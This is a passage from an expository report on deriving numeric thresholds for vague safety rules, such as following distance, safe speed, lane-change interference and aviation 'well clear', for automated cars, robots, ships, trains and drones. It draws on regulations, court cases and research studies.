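|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.7 m | 6.2 m | 6.7 m | 8.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 3.3 m | 13.7 m | 15.6 m | 22.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 5.0 m | 22.5 m | 26.7 m | 40.0 m |

The regulation's distances for cars are a little longer than the cautious results and about four to five times the optimistic ones. At 60 km/h, they are still shorter than the 30 metres given by the half-speedometer rule.

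The figures for cars follow a simple pattern. From 10 km/h upwards, the time gap is one second plus a hundredth of a second for each km/h. Multiplied by the speed v in m/s, this becomes

d_min = v + 0.036·v²

Like the regulation's distances, the braking formula for two cars at equal speed has one term that grows with speed and one that grows with its square. It gives the regulation's distances if the reaction time is one second, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes at about 5.1 m/s². Other pairs of braking rates fit equally well. There is no sign that the drafters derived the distances this way. According to a meeting record on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, South Korea's expert told the UN working party that traffic rules governed the time gaps, and that the regulation took its reference braking rates from a separate UN regulation on car brakes. The match still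 shows which physical assumptions would produce the distances in the table.

Elsewhere the regulation assumes a quicker machine. If another car cuts in at a lower, steady speed, the system has to avoid a collision as long as the time left before impact is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. Multiplying by v_rel turns this into a distance, v_rel²/(2·6) + 0.35·v_rel, which is the braking distance needed to shed the difference in speed plus an allowance of 0.35 seconds for delay. With these two values, following a car that can brake at 8 m/s² would take 11.6 metres at 60 km/h. The regulation requires 26.7 metres, so it asks for far more room in ordinary following than it expects the machine to need in an emergency.

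Keeping to the table is also not enough, because a separate paragraph requires the system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes with full force, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. On ice, a lead car with winter tyres might brake at 3 m/s² while the automated car can brake at only 1.5 m/s². At 60 km/h, the automated car would then need 52 metres, about twice the figure in the table, even with a delay of only 0.35 seconds.

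Above 60 km/h the table stops, and the system has to comply with the minimum following distances of the country it is driving in. The working party planned this, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that the group preparing the higher speeds wanted following distances in line with traffic rules. In Germany, a carmaker must then rely on the duty to leave enough room to stop, which has no figure for cars. Continuing the table's pattern to 130 km/h would give 83 metres, but the regulation doesn't extend it that far, so it gives no figure at the speeds where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

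### Robots working near people

Factories face the same problem when a robot arm shares its workspace with people. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 asks for a protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to stop if it is to come to rest before a person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes it as

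S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is the distance a person moving at speed v_h covers while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). The second is the robot's movement during its reaction time, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can get before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Like the car formula, this one adds a stopping distance to reaction time multiplied by speed. The car formula then subtracts the lead car's braking distance because that car is moving away, but here the person may be walking towards the robot and cannot be expected to brake, so their movement increases the required distance.

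The researchers worked this out for two small robot arms at a table. They assumed a human speed of 0.8 m/s, a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. With C at 8 centimetres and 2 centimetres for each position error, the safe distance is 0.35 metres. Most of the values come from the equipment, but the researchers chose the human speed, citing the small size of the workspace. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains and similar sensors around machines, fixes 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. With a human speed of 2.0 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.63 metres.

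The reaction time in the calculation also leaves out the delay from the camera that tracked people's hands. The camera updated ten times a second, so up to 0.1 seconds could pass before the controller received a new position, which is longer than the reaction time itself. Adding that delay would lengthen the distance by up to 11 centimetres. In trials lasting over a minute each, people and robots were less than 0.35 metres apart for between 0.5 and 4.6 seconds on average, depending on how strongly the researchers had set the robot to avoid hands.

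Even the stopping time of a humanoid robot is hard to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that it depends on how the robot is balancing and where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the person. The researchers therefore used the worst stopping time they had measured and declined to call the resulting distance certified.

C can also cover errors in the model itself. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts human movement by assuming constant acceleration. The paper acknowledges that real people move jerkily and relies on C to cover the difference. This can work if someone has measured how large the difference gets, but without that measurement C is an arbitrary number that makes the model look safe.

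These calculations now carry more legal weight. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed ISO/TS 15066 and turned recommended methods into requirements for the firms that install robots.

A longer distance also slows production, because the robot stops more often. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that recalculates the distance every 0.1 seconds, so the protected zone grows when the arm moves fast and shrinks when it slows. Even so, production took 11% longer than it would have if the robot had never had to stop for anyone.

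## Deriving a safe or reasonable speed

A safe following distance depends on one vehicle, which the controller can see and measure, but a safe speed must also allow for hazards that fog, a bend or parked cars may hide. Section 3 of the German road code, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires drivers to keep constant control of the vehicle and to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, to their own abilities, and to the vehicle and its load. Speed rules also serve purposes other than preventing collisions. Another paragraph of the code, which Esterle and colleagues quote, forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that the car impedes traffic, so a controller needs a lower bound on speed as well as an upper one.

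To set an upper bound on speed, the controller can calculate a maximum for each hazard and use the lowest. Bends limit speed because a car goes out of control when its tyres cannot supply the force that the turn requires. If the designer permits a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the highest speed on a bend with a radius of 100 metres is √(4 × 100), which is 20 m/s or 72 km/h. Limited visibility gives another maximum, which is harder to settle.

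### Stopping within the visible distance

Under the German code, drivers may go only as fast as lets them stop within the stretch of road they can see. A car at speed v covers v·t during its reaction time t and another v²/(2·a) while braking at a. At the highest permissible speed, these two distances exactly fill the visible distance d:

v·t + v²/(2·a) = d

Solving this for v gives

v = a(−t + √(t² + 2d/a))

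With 50 metres of visibility, a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², the formula gives a speed of 5 × (√21 − 1), or about 17.9 m/s (64 km/h). The table shows how the result changes with other values.

| Distance available | Braking | Reaction time | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 94 km/h |
| 50 m | 5 m/s² | 1.0 s | 64 km/h |
| 50 m | 3 m/s² | 1.0 s | 52 km/h |
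| 25 m (half of 50 m) | 5 m/s² | 1.0 s | 42 km/h |

The last row applies on roads so narrow that drivers might endanger oncoming vehicles. German law requires drivers there to be able to stop within half the distance they can see. Two drivers who first see each other 50 metres apart must both stop within that distance, so each has only 25 metres.

The code also caps speed at 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres, and requires drivers to go slower if conditions call for it. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The legal cap is therefore stricter than the formula when visibility is between 33 and 50 metres, but the formula is stricter in thicker fog. At 20 metres, the formula allows only 36 km/h, so a controller that stored only the cap would drive too fast.

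Austrian case law limits which braking values a designer may use. In 1965 Austria's Supreme Court held that the proper speed follows from values that experience has shown to ensure a reliable stop, not from the limiting values of sight and stopping distance. If a car achieves 5 m/s² only on a good surface, 64 km/h is too fast on a road whose surface the controller cannot judge. In 1978 the same court applied the duty to stop within sight to motorways at night. If the headlights show 60 metres of road, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and the reaction time is one second, the maximum speed is 72 km/h.

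For an automated car, d is the distance at which its sensors reliably detect an obstacle, and it varies with the obstacle. Radar might pick up a lorry through fog at 150 metres and miss a loose tyre at 40. The designer has to decide which obstacles the car must be able to stop for.

Hidden people are a harder case. BGN, a German accident insurer, warns that 50 km/h can be too fast on a street lined with parked cars, because somebody may run out between them. With the same braking and reaction time, the formula gives 30 km/h if the nearest person might appear 15 metres ahead, and 13 km/h if they might appear 5 metres ahead. But a child can step out at any distance, and the permitted speed approaches zero as d does. No controller could drive down a street using the formula alone, so somebody must also decide how likely a hidden person has to be before the car slows down.

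### The factors in Rule 6 of the COLREGs

Rule 6 requires ships to travel at a safe speed at all times, so that they can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within a distance "appropriate to the prevailing circumstances and conditions". *The Vagueness of COLREG versus Collision Avoidance Techniques* (2022), a review of collision-avoidance methods for autonomous ships, lists "safe speed" among the phrases that are unclear to software. The table covers each of the rule's twelve factors, ending with the six that apply to ships with radar.

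| Factor | Where it enters the formula |
|---|---|
| Visibility | sets d |
| Traffic density, including fishing fleets | nowhere |
| Manoeuvrability | stopping ability sets a and t; turning ability enters nowhere |
| Background light at night | shortens d |
| Wind, sea, current and nearby hazards | weather and current change a; a hazard can shorten d |
| Draught compared with the depth of water | changes a; the risk of grounding needs a separate limit |
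| Quality and limitations of the radar | changes d |
| Radar range scale in use | caps d |
| Effect of waves, weather and interference on radar | shortens d |
| Small craft, ice or debris that radar may miss | shortens d for those objects |
| Number, position and movement of ships on radar | nowhere |
| Better estimate of visibility from radar | makes d more accurate |

Even when a factor fits into the formula, someone must still measure how much it changes d or a. Traffic density and the movements of other ships do not fit because they affect how likely the ship is to need to stop or turn, while the formula assumes that there is always an obstacle at the edge of what the ship can detect. The formula also leaves out turning, the other way to avoid a collision. One formal rulebook for ships avoids these difficulties by reducing "safe speed" to a maximum velocity.

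Suppose a ship starts to slow 30 seconds after the order to stop, then loses 0.02 m/s of speed each second. Its maximum speed under the formula is nearly 11 knots with half a nautical mile of visibility and about 4.5 knots with 200 metres. Porathe (2019), in *Safety of autonomous shipping*, considers this reading of "safe speed" for restricted visibility and notes that crews cannot always follow it. In many parts of the world, ships regularly sail in fog so thick that nobody on the bridge can see the bow. Those ships could not move under the formula if only eyesight counted.

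Rule 6 does not go that far, since half of its factors concern what radar can add. But one of those factors is that radar may miss small craft, so relying on radar at 12 knots means accepting some risk to anyone in a small wooden boat.

A ship that slows too much can't steer, because a rudder works only while water flows past it. Under Rule 19, a ship that hears a fog signal ahead must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can still hold its course, and stop if necessary. A controller therefore needs to know this minimum speed, and must take care at any speed between it and a full stop.

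### State v. Stanko

Montana's old speed law also listed factors without weights, and the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) shows how this worked for human drivers. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new sports car for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour (137 km/h), then ticketed him. It was daylight, the road was dry and there was hardly any traffic, but the road was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional frost bumps.

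The officer considered 85 mph unreasonable but did not suggest a reasonable speed. In court, Montana's attorney general could not name one either. He confirmed that the roughly 190 officers on the road had no specific guidelines and used their own judgement.

Four of the seven judges found that the law did not give drivers fair notice of what speed would break it, and that it left a question of public policy to police officers, judges and juries. They said that working out a reasonable speed on that road would require "a calculation of sight distances and stopping distances for the particular vehicle". Highway engineers normally do this calculation, and the majority did not think average drivers were qualified to do it.

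A controller can do the calculation. The court put the clear view ahead at a minimum of 76 to 114 metres, the distance at which the officer had followed Stanko without losing sight of him. With a one-second reaction time, the formula gives 83 km/h for 76 metres and braking at 5 m/s², and 128 km/h for 114 metres and braking at 8 m/s². Stanko was driving faster than both speeds, but this does not prove that he was going too fast, because he may have been able to see much further than the gap between the two cars. The two results differ by 45 km/h, which supports the majority's point about fair notice.

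Three judges dissented. Chief Justice Turnage wrote that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because drivers had a numerical limit for about half of that time. A national limit of 55 mph applied from 1974 until the mid-1990s, according to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, had a better argument. The officer had testified that at 85 mph Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. The officer had applied the duty to stop within sight without doing any arithmetic.

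A vague law can still have clear cases. In another appeal a week later, the state argued that anybody driving faster than 100 mph should know that this was illegal. The Montana Supreme Court declined to decide whether the law was vague in that driver's case and referred to its ruling in Stanko's. Prosecutors could still bring reckless or careless driving charges against drivers who endangered others.

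The attorney general then asked the legislature for fixed limits, as the trade press reported in *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. A later version of the Montana Code Annotated caps speed on ordinary highways at 70 mph by day and 65 by night, but it keeps the vague requirement that drivers slow to whatever is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. A controller therefore has to check its speed against the conditions as well as the cap.

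### Restricted speed on American railways

American railways have already partly automated a rule like this. A train crew entering track that may be occupied often has to run at "restricted speed". The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) defines this as a speed that allows the train to stop within half the operator's range of vision and does not exceed 20 mph. If the crew can see 20 car lengths of clear track, they must be able to stop within 10. The agency says this duty takes precedence over any numerical maximum.

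Positive train control is an automatic system that can brake a train if the crew exceeds a limit. According to the advisory, in many configurations it enforces only the upper limit of restricted speed, and the crew remains responsible for keeping the train slow enough to stop in time. The Federal Railroad Administration's own regulation, *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2020), allows this. Under it, a system counts as preventing collisions between trains running at restricted speed if it enforces the railway's cap of 15 or 20 mph.

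The advisory lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 that appear to involve breaches of restricted speed or related signals. In five of them, the train was travelling at 20 mph or less when it hit something. In one of these, near Easton, Pennsylvania, a freight train ran into the back of a stationary one at 13 mph. Derailed wagons blocked the next track, and a third train hit them about a minute later. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025), the engineer had assumed that the train ahead was still moving. A curve hid it until he was about eight car lengths away, and braking did little in the last 17 seconds.

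At 13 mph, a train covers about 100 metres in 17 seconds. If that was roughly how far the engineer could see, he had to be able to stop within 50 metres. Suppose the brakes took five seconds to act and then slowed the train by 0.1 m/s each second. The formula gives a maximum speed of 6 mph, or 9 mph if the braking was three times as strong. The train was therefore going too fast for the conditions, even though it was well below the cap that the system enforced.

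Enforcing the whole rule would require equipment that can detect how far ahead the track is clear and estimate the stopping distance, which depends on the train's weight, the gradient, and ice or wet leaves on the rails. In this mode, positive train control does not detect standing trains or wrongly set switches. The NTSB has recommended that the railroad agency complete research on systems that could enforce the whole rule. It describes estimating restricted speed as "an inherently risky process" until such systems work.

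The advisory also reports that some crews rely on the enforced cap to satisfy the whole rule. The agency bases this on accident investigations and field observations, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Automatic enforcement of the cap may have made crews less careful about the rest of the rule. The danger is greater for a fully automated vehicle, because it has no crew to follow the part of the rule that the designer left out.

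### Driving slightly above the limit

Drivers often treat the speed limit as flexible. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored how well vehicles in data from the robotaxi company Waymo kept to the limit. A vehicle at or below the limit scores 1, and a faster one scores the limit divided by its speed, so driving 5% too fast scores about 0.95. One scene averaged 0.968. That average could result from everyone driving 3% too fast or from about a third of drivers going 10% too fast, and the second pattern is more dangerous.

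Manas and colleagues attribute a tolerance of 5% above the speed limit to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021). But McLachlan and colleagues also write that automated cars, like human drivers, must be able to stay within posted limits. These positions are compatible if the 5% only covers errors in measuring speed, but not if the car may aim for 5% above the limit.

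Driving even 5% faster can turn a safe stop into a collision. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay can stop from 50 km/h in about 33 metres. From 52.5 km/h, it would hit an obstacle at that distance at about 19 km/h.

The main argument for a tolerance is traffic flow. If most drivers exceed the limit, a car that obeys it forces others to brake or overtake, and both carry some risk. But a blanket percentage also applies on an empty street outside a school, where there is no flow to keep up with. Montana's later law handles this better by allowing drivers to exceed the limit by 10 mph when overtaking on a two-lane road in a marked passing zone. A car that has to gain 100 metres on a vehicle travelling at 65 mph needs 45 seconds at the 70 mph limit, but only 15 at 80 mph. The exception has a clear safety purpose, and a programmer can write its conditions as predicates. Where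 the law has no such exception, a designer who adds a tolerance is choosing to break it, and some carmakers let drivers make that choice through selectable speed profiles.

Any tolerance also depends on knowing the correct speed limit. McLachlan and colleagues tested three cars in and around London, two of which could read speed signs. One, a BMW, repeatedly read the same 30 mph sign as 80 mph. Stickers on the backs of vans and lorries also misled the cars, and the camera's reading seemed to override the correct value from the map. A controller that acted on such a reading could drive at 80 mph through a residential street and record that it was obeying the limit.

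### Driving too slowly

*Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) treats speeds below a lane's minimum or above its maximum as violations. It also requires an overtaking car to be faster than the other vehicle by a set amount. Together, these rules can leave no legal speed for overtaking. With a limit of 100 km/h and a required advantage of 10 km/h, a car must stay behind a lorry travelling at 92 km/h.

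Many roads have no posted minimum speed, so a designer has to define obstruction some other way. Esterle and colleagues cite earlier work that compares the car's speed with the average speed of nearby vehicles. If the car may drive at most 10 km/h slower than that average, and the others average 115 km/h in a 100 km/h zone, its minimum speed becomes 105 km/h, which is above the legal limit. The legal limit has to take priority, and the German rule allows for this with the words "without good reason".

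Fog creates a similar conflict, because a car that slows to 64 km/h may have much faster traffic behind it. The formula can also estimate this risk if v stands for the difference in speed. With 50 metres of visibility, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² can avoid a slower car ahead if the difference is no more than 64 km/h. People may need longer to realise how slowly the lights ahead are moving, and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds reduces the maximum difference to 47 km/h. A car doing 64 km/h is then at risk from drivers who exceed 111 km/h. This risk is a good reason to switch on the rear fog lights, but a weak reason to drive too fast to stop within the visible distance.

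A controller that always uses the lowest of several maximum speeds can record which one applied, whether it was set by a bend, the visibility, the legal limit or the vehicle ahead. If one of these limits slowed the car, the record shows the "good reason" that German law requires for driving slowly. If the car was holding up traffic while travelling well below all of them, its designer has made it too cautious.

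## Taking thresholds from how people drive, sail and fly

Physics gives a formula for a safe gap or speed, but the designer still has to choose the braking rate, the reaction time and the acceptable risk. Physics helps even less with words such as "impede", which depend on how other people respond. A designer can instead observe what competent people do and derive the threshold from that.

Deriving a threshold from recorded behaviour takes four steps. The designer chooses a population, such as drivers on Chinese motorways, finds comparable situations in the recordings, and picks a quantity to measure. The last step, deciding which point on that quantity's distribution separates acceptable conduct from a violation, is the hardest to justify.

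Chinese law forbids driving "over or on the dividing line" between motorway lanes, but every lane change crosses that line. To set a limit on how long a car may overlap it, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, measured 1,753 complete lane changes in aerial recordings of four Chinese highways. The cars overlapped the line for 2.8 seconds on average, and 99% of them for no more than six seconds, so the group chose six seconds as the limit. The table shows the limits that other percentiles would have given, calculated from the curve the group fitted to its data.

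| Share of lane changes accepted | Time limit | Lane changes in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.8 s | about 263 |
| 95% | 4.7 s | about 88 |
| 99% | 6.0 s | about 17 |

The recordings give no basis for choosing one row over another. American highway engineers have traditionally used the 85th percentile as a guide when setting speed limits. Yu and colleagues were designing a monitor to report violations to the authorities, so they had reason to report only the slowest 1% of lane changes. That reason does not justify a controller taking six seconds over its own lane changes.

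### When a lane change impedes another driver

Drivers in China who change lanes must not "impede the normal running" of vehicles in the other lane. Yu and colleagues turned this into two principles. "No Crashes" requires the driver to leave a safe distance, and "No Changes" requires the driver not to make anyone else brake or swerve noticeably.

They then defined "noticeably". For braking, they used 0.7 m/s², because under a UN regulation on brakes, brake lights should stay off when a vehicle slows more gently than that. For swerving, they measured how far cars normally wander within a lane. They took a band two standard deviations either side of the average, which reached 0.58 metres from the lane's centre on one side and 0.37 metres on the other. If the driver behind left this band during the lane change, they counted this as interference.

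They excluded cases in which the car behind was already braking, was already outside the band or did not stay in its lane. Of the 767 lane changes left, 33 clearly disturbed the driver behind. A computer search then found the line that best separated acceptable lane changes from the others:

d_min = 13.6 − 3.4·Δv

Here d_min is the minimum distance to the car behind in metres, and Δv is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the car behind, in m/s. The minimum is 13.6 metres at equal speeds, and it rises to 30.6 metres if the car behind is 5 m/s (18 km/h) faster. The group capped the distance at 50 metres.

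The line wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed eight violations. If the 33 clear cases were the ones it should have caught, it caught 25, and about 86% of its flags were false. This is a poor result, since the group wanted few false accusations. Their threshold for left turns across oncoming traffic requires the two cars to reach the point where their paths cross at least 3.4 seconds apart. It produced only nine false accusations but missed 42 violations. The researchers noticed that 3.4 seconds is also the slope of the lane-change line, and concluded that people accept the same time difference on any road. This is weak evidence, because both values depend on the rate of false accusations the group allowed, which was up to 24% in one case and 6% in the other.

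The result also depends heavily on the analysis. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same collection of recordings, set the braking threshold at 0.35 m/s² and arrived at minimums of 14 metres and 2.3 seconds to a collision. When the car behind is 18 km/h faster, those minimums allow a gap of 14 metres, less than half of what the later formula requires.

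*Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* had already built the earlier values into a controller by the time the later version appeared. That paper lists the speed advantage needed for overtaking as 15 m/s, whereas the earlier study, citing official driving guidance, gives 15 km/h. The 15 m/s figure is probably a slip, but a controller that used it under a 120 km/h limit could not overtake anything faster than 66 km/h.

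Newer work lets the threshold vary with more circumstances. *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies quantile regression to recordings of drivers in Shanghai. The designer still has to choose a percentile, and the method then estimates its value for each set of circumstances. The paper's interpretation of the rules raised the minimum time to collision at the start of a lane change by 1.24 seconds.

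### Asking pilots and ships' officers

Recordings show what people do, but not where they think a boundary lies. Ott (2014), in *Well Clear*, tested where 34 pilots placed that boundary, using a simulator at a NASA laboratory. Half were airline or commercial pilots and half flew in general aviation, which mostly means small private aircraft. Each pilot watched 64 short scenarios on a cockpit traffic display, in which another aircraft approached on a collision course from one of eight directions. Pilots clicked a mouse when they judged that the other aircraft was no longer "well clear".

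On average, the pilots clicked when an aircraft straight ahead was 10.9 km away, or when one directly behind was 4.7 km away. The aircraft ahead was then 38 seconds from a collision and the one behind was 149 seconds away, because an aircraft catching up from behind closes the gap slowly. Ott concluded that pilots judge the boundary by time for aircraft ahead and by distance for aircraft behind. A controller that used one distance for all directions would therefore match their judgement poorly.

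Individuals varied widely around these averages. When airline and commercial pilots flying at 150 knots in light traffic met a manned aircraft head-on, their average distance was 10.7 km, with a standard deviation of 7.7 km. The range within one standard deviation of the average is 3 to 18 km, so the choice of percentile could change the threshold sixfold.

General aviation pilots left more room on average from every direction, but Ott warned that a reliable comparison of the two groups would need about 240 pilots. The general aviation pilots may also have been cautious because the task was unfamiliar, since most had no experience with traffic displays and the simulator had no view out of the window. Pilots' descriptions of the boundary also differed from how they flew. When Ott asked them to draw it, 41% drew a circle.

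An officer at sea first has to decide what kind of encounter the ship is in, because the duties differ. When two ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard, but when they cross, only one has to give way. Rule 14 of the COLREGs defines head-on as "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" without giving an angle. Park, Park and colleagues reviewed nearly 50 earlier studies in *A Study on the Vagueness in sailing rule of COLREGs* and found that the sector treated as head-on ranged from 0 to 120 degrees.

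The group then surveyed 101 seafarers, navigators and pilots, who looked at radar pictures of 21 encounters and rated each on a five-point scale. They were unsure whether a ship approaching from 8 degrees off the bow was meeting them head-on or crossing. Under Rule 14, an officer who is in any doubt must assume that the situation is head-on, so the threshold belongs at the outer edge of the doubtful range rather than at 8 degrees.

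The respondents were also unsure whether a ship approaching from 160 degrees was overtaking or crossing. Under Rule 13 it is overtaking, because it is coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, which is 112.5 degrees from the bow. That definition applies whatever the survey found, but designers should know that the people on other ships may not act on it. Some researchers have proposed learning what "early and substantial" action means from ship-tracking data instead of opinions.

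### Reference drivers

A reference driver is a model of a competent human that testers can run through any simulated situation. UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated lane keeping system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, and its guidance includes two reference drivers.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the first model handles another car cutting in. The simulated driver notices the car once it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The regulation gives no source for these values, although a Japanese industry document provides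 some background.

Suppose the other car is 36 km/h slower. The model driver closes 11.5 metres of the gap before starting to brake and another 9.5 metres while slowing to the other car's speed, so it avoids a collision only if the gap is at least 21 metres. The regulation's separate formula for the machine, with a 0.35-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², gives a minimum gap of 11.8 metres. If both calculations start from the same moment, the machine has to avoid a collision when a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, even though the model driver could not.

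Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving on ordinary roads. In each case, another car cut in and the driver avoided a crash by braking. The researchers replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three cases. The second model, which brakes in proportion to the danger, generally braked much earlier than the drivers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still uses this second model.

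The three crashes are a serious problem for a benchmark, since a manufacturer could call a collision unpreventable when an ordinary volunteer had prevented it. But the sample favours the humans because it includes only events in which they succeeded. A fairer test would add crashes that attentive drivers failed to avoid.

The test result also depends on how testers describe the manoeuvre. Regulation No. 157 reduces a cut-in to a few numbers and assumes that the other car keeps a constant forward speed. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared such simplified cut-ins with the original movements recorded on German motorways and found that the simplification significantly changed which simulations ended in failure.

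Waymo compares its robotaxis with a stricter reference driver called NIEON, short for non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. No real driver is that attentive all the time. The model's reaction time varies with how quickly the signs of a conflict build up.

The UN's newer work on automated driving moves away from prescribing one driver model. A proposed amendment to the UN's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, listed on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and could use reference drivers, data on real behaviour or both. The amendment does not presume that any approach is better. Manufacturers could therefore drop a poor model, but could also choose the comparison that suits their car.

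### From common practice to reasonable practice

All of these methods assume that what most competent people do is reasonable. The main argument for this is fairness. Yu and colleagues point out that it is hard to persuade drivers they broke a rule, let alone penalise them, if most others drive the same way. Another argument is predictability, since drivers plan around what they expect others to do.

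But common practice can be negligent. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply them. Tailgating is the obvious example on the road. When Yu and colleagues ran their monitor on the highway recordings, 84% of the 18,261 vehicles it checked were following the vehicle ahead at less than the 50 metres Chinese law requires. Congestion explains much of this, but the earlier study also found a car travelling at 70 km/h just 8 metres behind another, a gap of less than half a second.

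Tailgating also affects the lane-change formula, which lets a car move into a lane 13.6 metres ahead of another travelling at the same speed. That leaves the driver behind with about a quarter of the legal following distance. Under the "No Changes" principle, the lane change counts as harmless if that driver accepts the short gap without braking.

A controller's thresholds can be learned only from careful drivers, such as instructors or people with clean records. This is better than learning from every manoeuvre that ended safely, which would still include most tailgating, because a tailgater can avoid a crash until the car ahead brakes hard. Somebody has to decide which drivers are careful, but people may agree on that more easily than on a safe distance in metres.

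Designers could also use physics to set a minimum and use observed practice only to choose thresholds above it, but a strict minimum would rule out much ordinary driving. In the Chinese recordings, most lane changes left less than the safe distance under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework, including many that disturbed nobody. The framework allows for very hard braking, which is rare, so designers must still decide how much risk to accept.

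Practice also varies from place to place. The UN model treats a car 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane as starting to cut in, but in the Chinese data that position is normal on one side of the centre. The proposed UN guidance would have manufacturers take national differences into account. That makes sense for thresholds based on what other drivers expect, but the distance a car needs to stop doesn't depend on the country.

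The last objection is that machines see and react differently from people. A human's following distance allows for about a second of reaction time, which a controller may not need. It also relies on human eyesight, which may recognise a loose tyre sooner than a controller's radar does. Copying the human distance could therefore be too cautious in some situations and too risky in others. The objection has much less force for "impede" or "readily apparent", because a driver who has to brake for a car cutting in needs the same time to react whether a person or a program is steering that car.

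## Setting a threshold from a collision-risk target: "well clear" in aviation

US right-of-way rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft. Aviation engineers took a different approach to quantifying this phrase, starting from a level of collision risk and calculating the corresponding separation. Their papers document most of the steps, including some that had little to do with risk.

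A pilot on board judges by eye whether another aircraft is well clear, but a drone needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft by radar or radio and works out where the drone can safely steer. The system tries to keep the drone well clear with gentle, early manoeuvres and, if that fails, uses a sharp, late one to prevent a collision. Engineers already had methods for testing collision avoidance, because many crewed aircraft carry TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend when a collision threatens. They could not test whether a system kept a drone well clear until someone defined where "well clear" ends.

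### Treating the phrase as a level of risk

Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, thought the rule's subjectivity was "likely intentional", to leave room for pilots' judgement. A 2009 workshop sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had described well clear as a safe distance that does not cause anyone to start a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel and colleagues found this hard to use because the boundary would move whenever the collision-avoidance equipment changed.

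One proposal is to treat "well clear" as a separation standard, which is the term ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, uses for the smallest displacement that keeps the risk of collision acceptable. Deciding how far is "well clear" then means finding the separation below which the risk is no longer acceptable, and most of that can be done by simulation.

The group used a statistical model of how aircraft fly when no controller is directing them, built from a year of American radar data. The group used this model to generate ten million encounters, each starting with the two aircraft about three nautical miles apart and neither trying to avoid the other. For each position of one aircraft relative to the other, the group calculated the share of encounters passing through that position that led to a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet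 (30 metres) vertically. If two encounters pass through a position and one leads to a near collision, the risk at that position is 50%.

Simulations count near collisions because actual collisions are too rare for good statistics, as *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) explains. This works only if the same share of near collisions become actual collisions in every kind of encounter, which Weibel and colleagues assume.

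For another aircraft at the same altitude and 4,000 feet straight ahead, the risk was 10%. The risk fell to 5% at about 8,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to the sides and behind. The distance ahead corresponded to an average of about 45 seconds to the closest point of approach. A vertical limit of 300 feet was slightly more than enough to cover the 5% region.

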